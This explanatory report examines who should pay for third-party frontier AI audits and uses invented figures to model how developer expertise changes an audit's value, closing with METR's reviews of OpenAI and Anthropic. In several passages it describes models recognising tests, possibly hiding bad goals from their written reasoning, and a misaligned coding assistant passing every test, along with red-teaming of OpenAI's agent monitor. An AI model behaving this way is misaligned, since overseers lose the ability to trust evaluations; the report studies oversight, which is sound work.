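# Who should pay for third-party AI audits, and how developer expertise affects their value

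## What third-party AI audits are and who pays for them now

A third-party AI audit is an outside body's examination of an AI model or of the safety practices of its developer, the company that trains it. Auditors may run their own tests on the model, read the developer's internal test results, talk to its staff, or assess whether its reasons for releasing the model are sound. Most auditors focus on the most capable models, known as frontier models, and on severe harms. They examine whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it might deceive or work against the people who run it.

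Some writers define "audit" more strictly than this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for rigorous checks based on deep access to non-public information, and sorts such audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Audits at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry them out. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it should not be considered to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because that early work consisted of informal pilots. The broad definition covers all of these activities, from a short test of one model to a team with desks in the developer's office.

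Outside evaluators have only recently begun working inside AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic, which had signed a White House accord on outside evaluation, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR staff access much like an employee's. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would work within the company. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months. Safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's programme falls far short of what the company had promised.

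### Three things an audit can do for a developer

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build frontier models, distinguishes three functions of what it calls third-party assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, the auditor checks the developer's own evidence. The auditor may rerun tests, usually those with surprising results or scores close to a danger threshold. The auditor may also examine whether a test measures the right thing, since a quiz about pathogens may measure ordinary knowledge of microbiology more than the ability to build a weapon. A third method is to review the argument from test results to the decision to release. Each method has blind spots. A reviewer who studies only a test's design will miss a bug in the code that ran it, and one who reads only the safety argument learns how the safeguards should work, which may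 differ from how they actually work.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a case of confirmation. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible, to find out how capable a malicious user could make it in biology or hacking. Few outside organisations have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI showed its methods and results to outside reviewers over several weeks, changed the procedure in response to their comments, and gave reasons for the recommendations it did not adopt.

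To test whether a developer's conclusion is robust, auditors need to use a different method from the developer's. A conclusion deserves more trust if two teams reach it by different methods than if one team repeats the other's steps. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deceptive behaviour by models, ran its own tests on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. It saw less misbehaviour than in earlier models, but Argon also remarked more often that it might be in a test, which lowered Apollo's confidence in the improvement. Auditors can also test robustness by deliberately attacking a system. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and they found several new weaknesses.

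Supplementation is closer to hiring help. An outside body steps in when the developer lacks a biosecurity specialist or an experienced hacker, or has too few people for a busy period of testing. Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, is one of the four organisations in OpenAI's programme, and the main readers of its findings will be OpenAI's own researchers. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work.

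That description seems fair, and it matters for who should pay. A developer that buys skills it lacks gets most of the benefit itself, so it has an ordinary commercial reason to pay. But much of the benefit of confirmation goes to customers, governments and members of the public who need to know whether to believe the developer.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguishes auditors who generate new facts about a model from those who analyse facts supplied by the developer. He thinks the skills differ enough that it is unclear whether any one organisation should do both. The costs also differ, because generating facts requires access to the model and a good deal of computing, while analysis mainly requires documents and expert time.

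### Choosing, paying, reading and acting

An AI audit involves four roles: choosing the auditor, paying for the audit, seeing the report, and being responsible for acting on it. Discussions of independence often treat these roles as one. A single party can hold all four, as when a developer hires a security firm, keeps the report private, and fixes only what it chooses to. A law could also divide the roles by having a regulator choose the auditor, requiring the developer to pay for the audit and fix the faults, and giving the public a summary of the report.

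Changing who pays for an audit does not by itself change who chooses the auditor, approves publication or acts on the findings. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, and some decline. Suppose two biology laboratories test a model under the terms the company set out in November 2025, and one accepts the money while the other refuses it and pays its staff from a donor's grant. OpenAI still invited both laboratories, and both signed non-disclosure agreements and need its approval before they publish. OpenAI also decides what, if anything, to change in the model. The grant-funded laboratory has no fee to lose, but OpenAI could still decline to invite it again or refuse it permission to publish.

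A real arrangement from late 2026 has much the same shape. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce set out the terms on which its staff will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour:

- OpenAI selected Transluce for the programme, and must also approve each member of staff who takes part. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
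- Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and a workspace.
- Transluce controls the text of its public report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of non-public information. The public version may contain no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete version.
- The published terms include no duty on OpenAI to act on the findings.

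Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This reporting protects readers regardless of who pays for the audit.

### How audits are financed at the end of 2026

Auditors rely mainly on donations, fees from AI companies, free use of models and computing, and government budgets. Many rely on more than one.

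Donations fund much of the nonprofit work. METR relies mainly on donations from foundations and individuals and has accepted no funding from AI companies. Transluce also asks for donations, for instance in *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*.

The largest known fee arrangement is between Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture will place evaluators inside Anthropic and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic pays for the work directly. When it announced the arrangement, it said that the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, and that it was paying because neither source existed yet. Accenture is also a large customer of Anthropic, so each company pays the other.

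Some nonprofits charge developers too. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, explains in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges for-profit developers market rates where practical, because free work would subsidize private companies. It caps this income at 10% of its yearly revenue to protect its independence. METR refuses company money to protect its own independence. Both positions are reasonable, but avoiding subsidies to companies conflicts with staying financially independent of them.

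AI developers also support auditors with free access to their models. METR uses a significant quantity of free tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill for their models, and OpenAI offers its auditors model credits as one form of compensation. Access to an unreleased model is harder to replace than a fee, because a donor can cover the fee but only the developer can provide the access.

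Public institutes do some of the testing themselves. According to OpenAI's response in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI) tested the o3 model's abilities in hacking and biology. The UK AI Security Institute tested o3's abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, its capacity to act autonomously, and an early version of its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that testing by these two institutes has uncovered safety problems that developers fixed before release. Public money also goes to private auditors. The UK institute is among METR's funders, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical assistance.

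| Auditor | Type | Main source of money | What developers contribute | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Donations; a small contract with the European AI Office | Free tokens and model access, no fees | METR |
| FAR.AI | Nonprofit | Philanthropy | Fees, up to 10% of revenue | *We are committed to transparency* |
| Transluce (OpenAI pilot) | Nonprofit | Appeals to donors | Computing, devices and workspace, no fee | Transluce |
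| Accenture (Anthropic work) | Consulting company | Commercial business | Direct payment by Anthropic | Stanciuc |
| UK AI Security Institute and US CAISI | Government bodies | Public budgets | Early access to models | Future of Life Institute |

Companies that use AI can also commission evaluations. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its clients. The Frontier Model Forum says that the field still has to develop sustainable funding, among other things, and that few organisations can yet do this work to a high standard.

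### Why the payer matters

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. For example, a factory and its customers agree on a price, but the neighbours breathe the factory's smoke. Similarly, an AI developer might sell model access to a customer who uses it to attack a hospital's computers, harming patients who had no part in the sale. Courts or bad publicity may make the developer bear some of the loss, but probably not all of it.

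Externalities affect how many audits take place. Suppose, with invented figures, that an audit costs $2 million and that the faults it reveals would, on average, have cost the developer $1 million and everyone else $10 million. Society avoids $11 million in losses by spending $2 million. But a developer that counts only its own losses would spend $2 million to save $1 million, so it doesn't buy the audit. If a donor or government pays more than half the price, the audit becomes worthwhile for the developer too, unless the staff time and the risk of an embarrassing report deter it.

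Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors who work with several companies carry lessons from one to the next, so a developer that pays for an audit may improve its competitors' safety at its own expense. They also warn that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones bear a cost that their rivals avoid.

An auditor is independent if it can reach a conclusion and state it without suffering for it. Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's policy, quoted in Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), has a more probing test, which is whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust" in the result if METR published every conflict of interest in full. Bak-Coleman thinks donors with investments in AI companies raise the same doubt as the companies themselves.

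Independence matters more in AI than in fields where anybody can inspect the product, because the evidence is often secret and the public has to take the auditor's word. If the company being audited also decides whether the auditor gets another contract, the auditor has a reason to soften bad news. Social ties can also put pressure on auditors, even those paid by a charity. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors who receive a badge and a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays come to see the employees almost as friends.

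The payer who is best for keeping audits honest may not be the one who can fund the most audits. METR, which takes no money from developers, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic alone expects to invest at least fourteen times that over five years in its arrangement with Accenture.

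## How a developer's prior knowledge changes what an audit is worth

How much a developer would willingly pay for an audit depends partly on what it already knows. A company that has never tested whether its model could help someone make a weapon may learn a great deal from an outside test, while one whose own biologists have spent months on the question may learn very little from the same test by the same auditor.

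Decision theorists measure this difference by how much information improves decisions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of information as the largest reduction in expected loss it makes possible, compared with the best choice available without it. The value is never negative, because the person can ignore the information, and it is zero if no possible result would change the decision. The paper is about people, such as doctors, who get advice from an AI system, but the definition applies equally well to a developer who gets a report from an auditor.

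### The decision to release a model

Suppose a developer has trained a model and must either release it or withhold it. The developer gains B from releasing a safe model, loses L from releasing an unsafe one, and gets 0 from withholding. The developer's prior, q, is the probability it assigns before the audit that the model is unsafe. The auditor flags an unsafe model with probability s and wrongly flags a safe one with probability f.

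Without an audit, releasing the model is worth (1−q)B − qL on average. The developer releases if this is positive, which happens when q is below B/(B+L). Otherwise it withholds the model and gets 0.

With an audit, the developer releases only if the auditor passes the model. A safe model passes with probability 1−f and an unsafe one slips through with probability 1−s, so the average payoff is (1−q)(1−f)B − q(1−s)L. The private value of the audit is the improvement on the unaided decision, or 0 if there is none:

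V = max{0, [(1−q)(1−f)B − q(1−s)L] − max(0, (1−q)B − qL)}

Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a safe model gains the developer B = $10 million, releasing an unsafe one loses L = $30 million, and the auditor catches 90% of unsafe models but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If q is the probability that the model is unsafe, following the auditor's verdict is worth 9 − 12q million dollars on average, and releasing without an audit is worth 10 − 40q million. Without an audit, the developer releases whenever q is below 0.25.

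- Below 0.25, the audit is worth (9 − 12q) − (10 − 40q) = 28q − 1. This is positive once q exceeds 1/28, or about 0.036.
- Above 0.25, the developer would have withheld the model, so the audit is worth 9 − 12q. This falls to zero at q = 0.75.
- At exactly 0.25 the developer has no preference between releasing and withholding, and the value peaks at 6.0.

If the developer's prior probability of "unsafe" is below 0.036 or above 0.75, neither verdict would change its decision. With a prior of 0.02, a flag raises the probability only to about 0.16, so the developer still releases. With a prior of 0.9, a pass lowers it only to 0.5, so the developer still withholds.

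### The same audit for a novice and for an expert

A novice developer that has done no testing and has a prior of 0.2 that its model is unsafe would release it without an audit. An audit stops an unsafe release in 18% of cases (0.2 × 0.9), which avoids an expected loss of 0.18 × 30 = 5.4. It also blocks a safe release in 8% of cases (0.8 × 0.1), which causes an expected loss of 0.08 × 10 = 0.8. The developer's net gain from the audit is 5.4 − 0.8 = 4.6.

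Now take an expert that started with the same prior but has already run an internal test as accurate as the auditor's. Assume that the two tests make their errors independently. Before either test, the possible results have these probabilities:

| Internal test | Outside audit | Model is safe | Model is unsafe | Chance of "unsafe" given both results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 64.8% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
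| Pass | Flag | 7.2% | 1.8% | 20% |
| Flag | Pass | 7.2% | 1.8% | 20% |
| Flag | Flag | 0.8% | 16.2% | 95.3% |

Without an audit, the expert releases a model that passes its internal test and withholds one that the test flags. If the auditor flags a model that passed internally, the two results cancel out and the expert's probability of "unsafe" returns to its prior of 20%. That is below its threshold of 25%, so it still releases the model. The audit changes the decision only when the internal test flags the model and the auditor passes it. The probability again returns to 20%, and the expert releases a model it would have withheld. This gains 0.072 × 10 = 0.72 from safe models and loses 0.018 × 30 = 0.54 from unsafe ones, so the audit is worth 0.18.

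The novice therefore values the audit about 25 times as highly as the expert does, mainly because the expert's own staff have already run a first test. In this example, the first test is worth 4.6 whether a developer's staff or outsiders run it.

The result also depends on the prior. The table below repeats the calculation for other priors, with the same stakes and error rates.

| Prior before any test | Audit's value to a novice | Audit's value to an expert with its own test |
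|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 0.10 | 1.80 | 0.54 |
| 0.20 | 4.60 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 6.00 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 1.80 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.54 |

At a prior of 0.25, the audit is worth the most to the novice and nothing to the expert. But at priors below about 0.06 or above about 0.63, the expert values it more. At 0.9, for example, developers would release the model only after it passed two tests. A single audit is therefore worth nothing to a novice with no internal test, but it is useful to an expert whose internal test the model has already passed.

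Amin and colleagues give a medical example of the same effect. One person in a thousand has a disease. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them flags a patient and the other's result is unknown, the chance of disease is 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient, the chance is 83.1%. Amin and colleagues also prove that the ratio of a signal's added value to its value alone can be any number from zero upwards.

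Economists call two sources of information substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. The strict definition in Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, requires the relation to hold in every decision problem. Internal testing and audits meet neither definition, because internal testing mostly replaces an audit for a developer in real doubt about its model but can make an audit worth buying for one that is nearly sure either way.

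### What the audit is worth to everyone else

Suppose releasing the unsafe model does total harm of 100, of which the developer bears 30 through lawsuits and lost business. Suppose also that a safe release has a total benefit of 10, all of which goes to the developer. Both developers have a prior of 0.2 before any test.

Without an audit, the novice releases the model, and the average effect on social welfare is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. With the audit, it is 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 5.2. The audit therefore adds 17.2 to social welfare, almost four times what it is worth to the novice. Of this, 12 comes from not releasing an untested model, which a ban would also have achieved, and 5.2 comes from telling safe models apart from unsafe ones.

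The expert's internal test already brings social welfare to 5.2. If an outside pass only persuades the expert to release a model that its own test had flagged, social welfare changes by 0.072 × 10 − 0.018 × 100 = −1.08, while the expert gains 0.18. The two conflicting results leave a 20% probability that the model is unsafe. The expert will release at any probability below 25%, but someone counting all the harm would release only below 10/110, or about 9%.

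The sign reverses if the model must pass both tests. The audit stops models that passed the internal test but failed the external one, which avoids 0.018 × 100 = 1.8 of harm and gives up 0.072 × 10 = 0.72 of benefit. Social welfare rises by 1.08. But the rule leaves the expert 0.18 worse off (0.72 of lost gains minus 0.54 of avoided losses) even if somebody else pays for the audit, so an expert with these stakes would not volunteer for it.

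In this example, a donor or government that funded audits of the expert developer without a condition on release would make outsiders worse off. Spending the same money on audits of novices would do a great deal of good without that condition, relying only on the novices' self-interest.

If developers were liable for all 100 of the harm, the audit would be worth as much to each of them as to society. The expert would want the model to pass both tests and would value the audit at 1.08. Without the audit, the novice would withhold the model, and it would value the audit at 5.2.

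The expert's result is sensitive to the assumption about benefits. If customers gain too, so that a safe release is worth more than 25 in total, social welfare rises when passing a third-party audit persuades the expert to release. The novice's result is less sensitive, since its audit still adds 15.6 to social welfare when total benefits are 30.

Brundage and colleagues argue that developers' internal evaluations fall short because developers have a limited understanding of the risks their systems pose to the outside world and because their incentives are misaligned. Better information improves their understanding but does much less to fix their incentives. The expert in the example, for instance, understands the test results perfectly and still releases too readily.

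### Audits that repeat the developer's mistakes

Assuming that the two tests err independently is generous, because teams that use the same questions and the same grading software will tend to miss the same faults. If the auditor's test always gives the same result as the internal one, the expert learns nothing from it, and its value falls from 0.18 to 0. If it copies the internal result half the time and is independent otherwise, its value is 0.09, and the social gain from requiring a pass on both tests falls by half, to 0.54.

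Amin and colleagues measure overlap as the share of an adviser's evidence that the decision-maker already has. In their main model, somebody estimates an uncertain quantity, and the added value of the advice is

1/(τ₀ + τ_H) − 1/(τ₀ + τ_H + τ̃)

where τ₀ is the precision of the initial belief, τ_H is the precision of the person's own evidence, and τ̃ is the precision of whatever is new in the advice. The value falls as overlap grows, because less of the advice is new. It also falls steadily as the person's own expertise grows. A release decision doesn't follow such a smooth pattern, because a small change in belief matters only if it crosses the threshold for release.

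Overlap does more damage when the developer doesn't notice it. Suppose an expert developer starts with a 90% probability that its model is unsafe, and the model passes an internal test, which lowers that probability to 50%. An auditor then repeats the test, and the model passes again. The correct probability is still 50%, and the expert should withhold the model. But if it treats the audit as independent, it calculates 10% and releases the model. Averaged over all the models it tests, this mistake leaves the expert 1.8 worse off than having no audit. Amin and colleagues call the mistake correlation neglect, and show that it can make an informative signal harmful.

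An exact repeat can still serve as confirmation for outsiders, even though the developer learns nothing from it.

A developer that wants to learn from an audit benefits most from the ways the auditor differs from its own staff. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists scale and diversity among the strengths of third-party evaluation, since thousands of people are willing to take part and developers' staff come from a narrow range of backgrounds. Both make it less likely that everybody overlooks the same fault. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that access to the developer's own results lets evaluators put their findings in context and check the company's safety claims, though it carries some security risk and takes staff time. This access could also show auditors which methods the developer has already tried,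 but they might adopt its assumptions along with its data.

### When one audit is better than another

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell calls experiment A more informative than experiment B if, in every decision problem, a person who observes A can do at least as well as one who observes B, whatever the truth is. He proved that with two possible states, such as safe and unsafe, this is equivalent to being able to imitate B by adding random noise to A's results. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he describes the two-state comparison in terms of two kinds of error, which for an audit are false alarms and missed faults.

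An auditor who catches 95% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones is at least as good for every developer as one who catches 90% and wrongly flags 10%, whatever the developer's prior and stakes. Blackwell proved that this ranking holds when each audit is combined with the same independent test, so the better auditor is still at least as good for an expert developer that has an independent test of its own.

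This no longer holds if the auditor's errors overlap with those of the expert's internal test. At a prior of 0.5, an exact copy of that test adds nothing for the expert, while an independent auditor adds 0.3 even though its rates of 80% and 20% are poorer.

For many pairs of audits, which one is better depends on the developer's prior and on whose payoff is counted. The original auditor catches 90% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, while a stricter auditor catches 95% and wrongly flags 20%. A novice with a prior of 0.2 that its model is unsafe gets an average payoff of 6.6 with the original auditor and 6.1 with the stricter one, so it would hire the original if free to choose. Social welfare at that prior is higher with the stricter auditor, at 5.4 compared with 5.2. At a prior of 0.5, the novice would also prefer the stricter auditor, by 3.25 to 3.0.

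Blackwell's ordering also doesn't measure how much more one audit is worth than another, or determine whether experts value audits more than novices do. It doesn't imply that society gains when a developer is better informed, because it concerns people who make decisions based on their own losses, and the expert in the example used extra information to impose losses on others. *Blackwell without Priors* (2025) develops a related ordering that can rank more pairs of experiments, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

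An auditor's error rates depend partly on what the developer provides. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much they could see inside a model, how many queries they could make, and how large they were. The importance of each resource depended on the task:

- To estimate whether a model treated two groups differently, queries and computing mattered more than access to the model's internals.
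- To detect a developer that had substituted the model's answer to a different input, access was decisive.
- To detect lies by large language models, a first layer of internal access was crucial. When the auditing network faced kinds of lies it had not trained on, more access did not always help.

Most of the models in these experiments were tiny, so the exact quantities may not apply to frontier models. Still, the results suggest that more queries or computing can make up for an auditor's lack of deep access in some cases but not others.

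Auditors can also save money by starting with a cheap test. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) recommends simple tests first and more demanding ones only if the results are unclear or worrying. Its example is testing whether a model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in software. HonestCyberEval shows the model which code to examine, so a model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack. Success is only weak evidence of danger, so evaluators could then move on to BountyBench, which is closer to how security experts work, or to CyberGym, which covers many more weaknesses and appears to cost the most.

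The invented figures show how screening models before a full audit can help. Say the novice with a prior of 0.2 has a screening test that catches 99% of unsafe models but also flags 40% of safe ones. About 48% of models pass, and each has only a 0.4% chance of being unsafe, far too low to justify a full audit. The other 52% go to the auditor. If the two tests err independently, the novice's average payoff is 7.03, compared with 6.6 when every model gets a full audit, and only about half as many audits are needed.

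### Expertise in using the findings

The analysis so far has assumed that a developer can only release or withhold a system. In practice, a capable developer can also fix a fault, and in that case expertise raises the value of an audit.

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argue that a firm needs related knowledge of its own to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it, an ability they call absorptive capacity. They cite findings that firms which do their own research are better at using knowledge from elsewhere, and that students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than beginners did. Similarly, a developer that has built its own biological tests is more likely to understand why an auditor's test succeeded where its own failed, and what to change.

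Repairs are easy to add to the example. Suppose a skilled developer can repair any flagged model at a cost of 4, so that releasing it afterwards gains 6. It needs a flag to know where to look, and it spends the money even if the flag was a false alarm. With a prior of 0.2, the audit is worth:

| | Cannot repair faults | Can repair faults |
|---|---|---|
| No internal test | 4.60 | 6.16 |
| Internal test of equal quality | 0.18 | 0.36 |

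Skill at repair raises the audit's value in both rows, while skill at testing lowers it in both columns. Real experts usually have both skills, and in this example the effect of testing skill is much larger. Even if repairs were free, the expert would value the audit at only 0.72. A novice that understood and acted on one report in ten would gain 0.46 on average, more than the expert who pays 4 for repairs.

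Repairs also bring the expert's interests closer to society's. When the auditor flags a model that passed the internal test, the expert now prefers to repair it, and social welfare rises by 1.62 without a rule requiring models to pass both tests.

A grant that also paid for repairs could therefore do more good than one that bought only a verdict.

Expertise can also make a developer less receptive to an audit. Cohen and Levinthal warn that when everyone in a group shares the same specialised knowledge, the group may stop taking in outside ideas, a problem known as the "not-invented-here" syndrome. They cite a finding that project groups communicate less with outsiders the longer their members have worked together. Even when a specialist understands the auditor's report and can explain it to colleagues, the people who decide on the release need enough background to follow the explanation.

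Expertise in one field does not automatically carry over to another. Cohen and Levinthal note that learning is harder in unfamiliar areas and that expertise changes only gradually. A developer may have excellent tests for biological weapons but none for deception by the model. It is then in the same position as a novice on deception, and if its prior there is 0.2, a deception audit is worth 4.6 to it, regardless of its expertise in biology.

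### Overconfidence

A developer decides whether to buy an audit based on its own beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose the evidence supports a prior of 0.2, but an inexperienced and confident developer uses 0.02. It calculates that the audit is worth nothing and declines it, even though the audit would have been worth 4.6.

Giving an overconfident novice developer a free audit doesn't solve the problem. If the auditor flags the model, the novice raises its estimate of the risk from 2% to about 16%, which is still below its 25% threshold, and releases the model. Flags from two independent auditors would raise the estimate to 62% and change the novice's decision. A subsidy helps if a developer finds audits too expensive, but an overconfident developer needs more evidence or an obligation to act on the auditor's findings.

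Experts can be overconfident about their tests. Suppose an expert believes its internal test catches 90% of unsafe models, but it actually catches 50%. An outside audit would be worth 2.4 to the expert if it knew the true rate, but it expects a value of only 0.18. If it gets the audit anyway, it will override the auditor whenever the model passed the internal test, and will gain only 0.42. Such an expert may benefit most from audits of its testing methods, since these could correct the belief behind all its later decisions.

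Auditors can make the same mistake about their own tests. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) considers a coding assistant that is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. If misaligned, it writes insecure code 1% of the time. If it passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000. This calculation assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use. A misaligned model that can recognise every test will pass them all, so the auditor learns nothing from the passes about how it will behave later. In the decision model, s is then no longer fixed, and a developer that relies on an old estimate of it will trust a pass too much.

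### The size of the developer

A developer's size affects the value of an audit separately from its expertise. If B and L are both ten times as large, the audit is worth ten times as much, but the range of priors at which it is worth having stays the same. With a prior of 0.2, the original novice gains 4.6, a novice ten times as large gains 46, and one a tenth of the size gains 0.46. If the audit costs 2 regardless of the developer's size, the smallest novice won't buy it.

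A small developer may cause as much harm as a large one, because millions of people can download its model, but it can lose no more than it owns. Suppose the novice can lose at most 10, while an unsafe release still does harm of 100. The audit's private value falls from 4.6 to 0.18 × 10 − 0.8 = 1.0. If the novice can lose only 4, the private value is zero. The social value stays at 17.2 in both cases if the developer follows the auditor's verdict, but a developer with only 4 to lose would rather ignore it.

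Mougan and colleagues argue that regulators should weigh the burden of an evaluation against the developer's size and capacity, and consider how widely it distributes its model. There is reason to consider both. A small company whose model is used by only a few customers may have good reason to skip an expensive audit, but one that releases a powerful model to the public may skip it only because other people would bear most of the harm.

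## What outside evaluations have told experienced and inexperienced developers

No study has yet measured how an audit's value varies with the AI developer's expertise. The best evidence on expert developers comes from METR's reviews of work by OpenAI and Anthropic, published between October 2025 and November 2026. The evidence on less experienced firms comes from two early trials of an audit procedure and, outside AI, a long record of energy audits provided free to factories.

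In the decision model, an audit is worth something to a developer only if it might change what the developer does. An audit can also change how much outsiders trust the developer, which seems closer to Anthropic's stated purpose. In October 2026 Anthropic said that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it shows the information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. It hopes to narrow the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

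### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

METR (2025) was one of the outside reviewers of OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before releasing it. METR read a draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on an older model, and then met the researchers. OpenAI limited recommendations to those that were relevant to catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the model.

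METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so METR thought this test might determine whether OpenAI classified a model as "High" capability, the danger threshold in its safety framework.

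In response to its reviewers, OpenAI added training data about faulty procedures and built a new test from 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories but were not available online. It also began reporting refusals separately from failures, because a model that refuses to answer can look less capable than it is. The modified gpt-oss still scored below the expert baselines on both ProtocolQA and the new test. OpenAI concluded that the model had not reached High capability in biology or hacking, and released it.

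The review therefore changed the experiment but not the decision. It could have changed both, because OpenAI got the advice before release and the improved tests might have put the model over the threshold. METR made OpenAI's own test more accurate rather than adding a second test.

OpenAI reported acting on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all its reviewers, including nine of METR's. METR counted eight of its own as implemented and one as partly addressed. By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of its seven suggestions for drawing out more of the model's ability, but only two of its six suggestions for additional tests.

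OpenAI partly addressed the recommendation to publish clear criteria for High capability. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Readers of METR's review can be more confident that the test was good, but they cannot check whether OpenAI applied a standard it had set in advance.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested the modified model directly and found that it generally did better on biology tasks than DeepSeek R1, which SecureBio treated as the most capable open model then available. This mattered for the release because OpenAI also wanted to know whether gpt-oss would make dangerous knowledge easier to get than existing open models did. OpenAI then ran its own comparison with two newer open models and found that they had caught up. SecureBio's result was out of date within weeks,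 and OpenAI was better placed to update it.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports explain why it believes its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was practice for obligations that the company might later have under its own safety policy. It covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which Anthropic had already released, so no reviewer could have influenced the decision to release them.

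METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes unusually good access. METR saw the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review of it, and sample data from tests of the model's behaviour. It also questioned staff in writing and in interviews. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but an earlier version of its review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. Anthropic revised its report, and METR's final version lists three significant problems and nine minor ones.

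The three significant problems were gaps in the argument:

- The model might have bad goals that did not show in its written reasoning.
- It might have recognised that it was being tested, which would make its good behaviour less reassuring.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or corrupting the training data of later models.

METR probably helped Anthropic most by sending it a list of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not rewarded the model for making its written reasoning look harmless. Such rewards would make the reasoning weaker evidence of what the model was doing. Anthropic first replied that training had put a negligible amount of this pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.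 Anthropic also suggested steps to reduce the pressure in future models. This is the clearest example in these reviews of an expert developer learning something about its own model because an outsider asked.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low, but it thought several supporting claims were weak and noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

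The review in May was harsher. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development, relying partly on a survey about use of the model inside the company. METR (2026) thought the survey was weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before automating it fully. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because evidence gathered after the release, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model could not automate research and development.

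These two reviews show how much an audit's timing matters. An auditor working before the release of Opus 4.6 would have had no record of public use to rely on. METR might then have told Anthropic, in time to delay the model, that its case was inadequate, whereas by May the obvious remedy was to rewrite the report.

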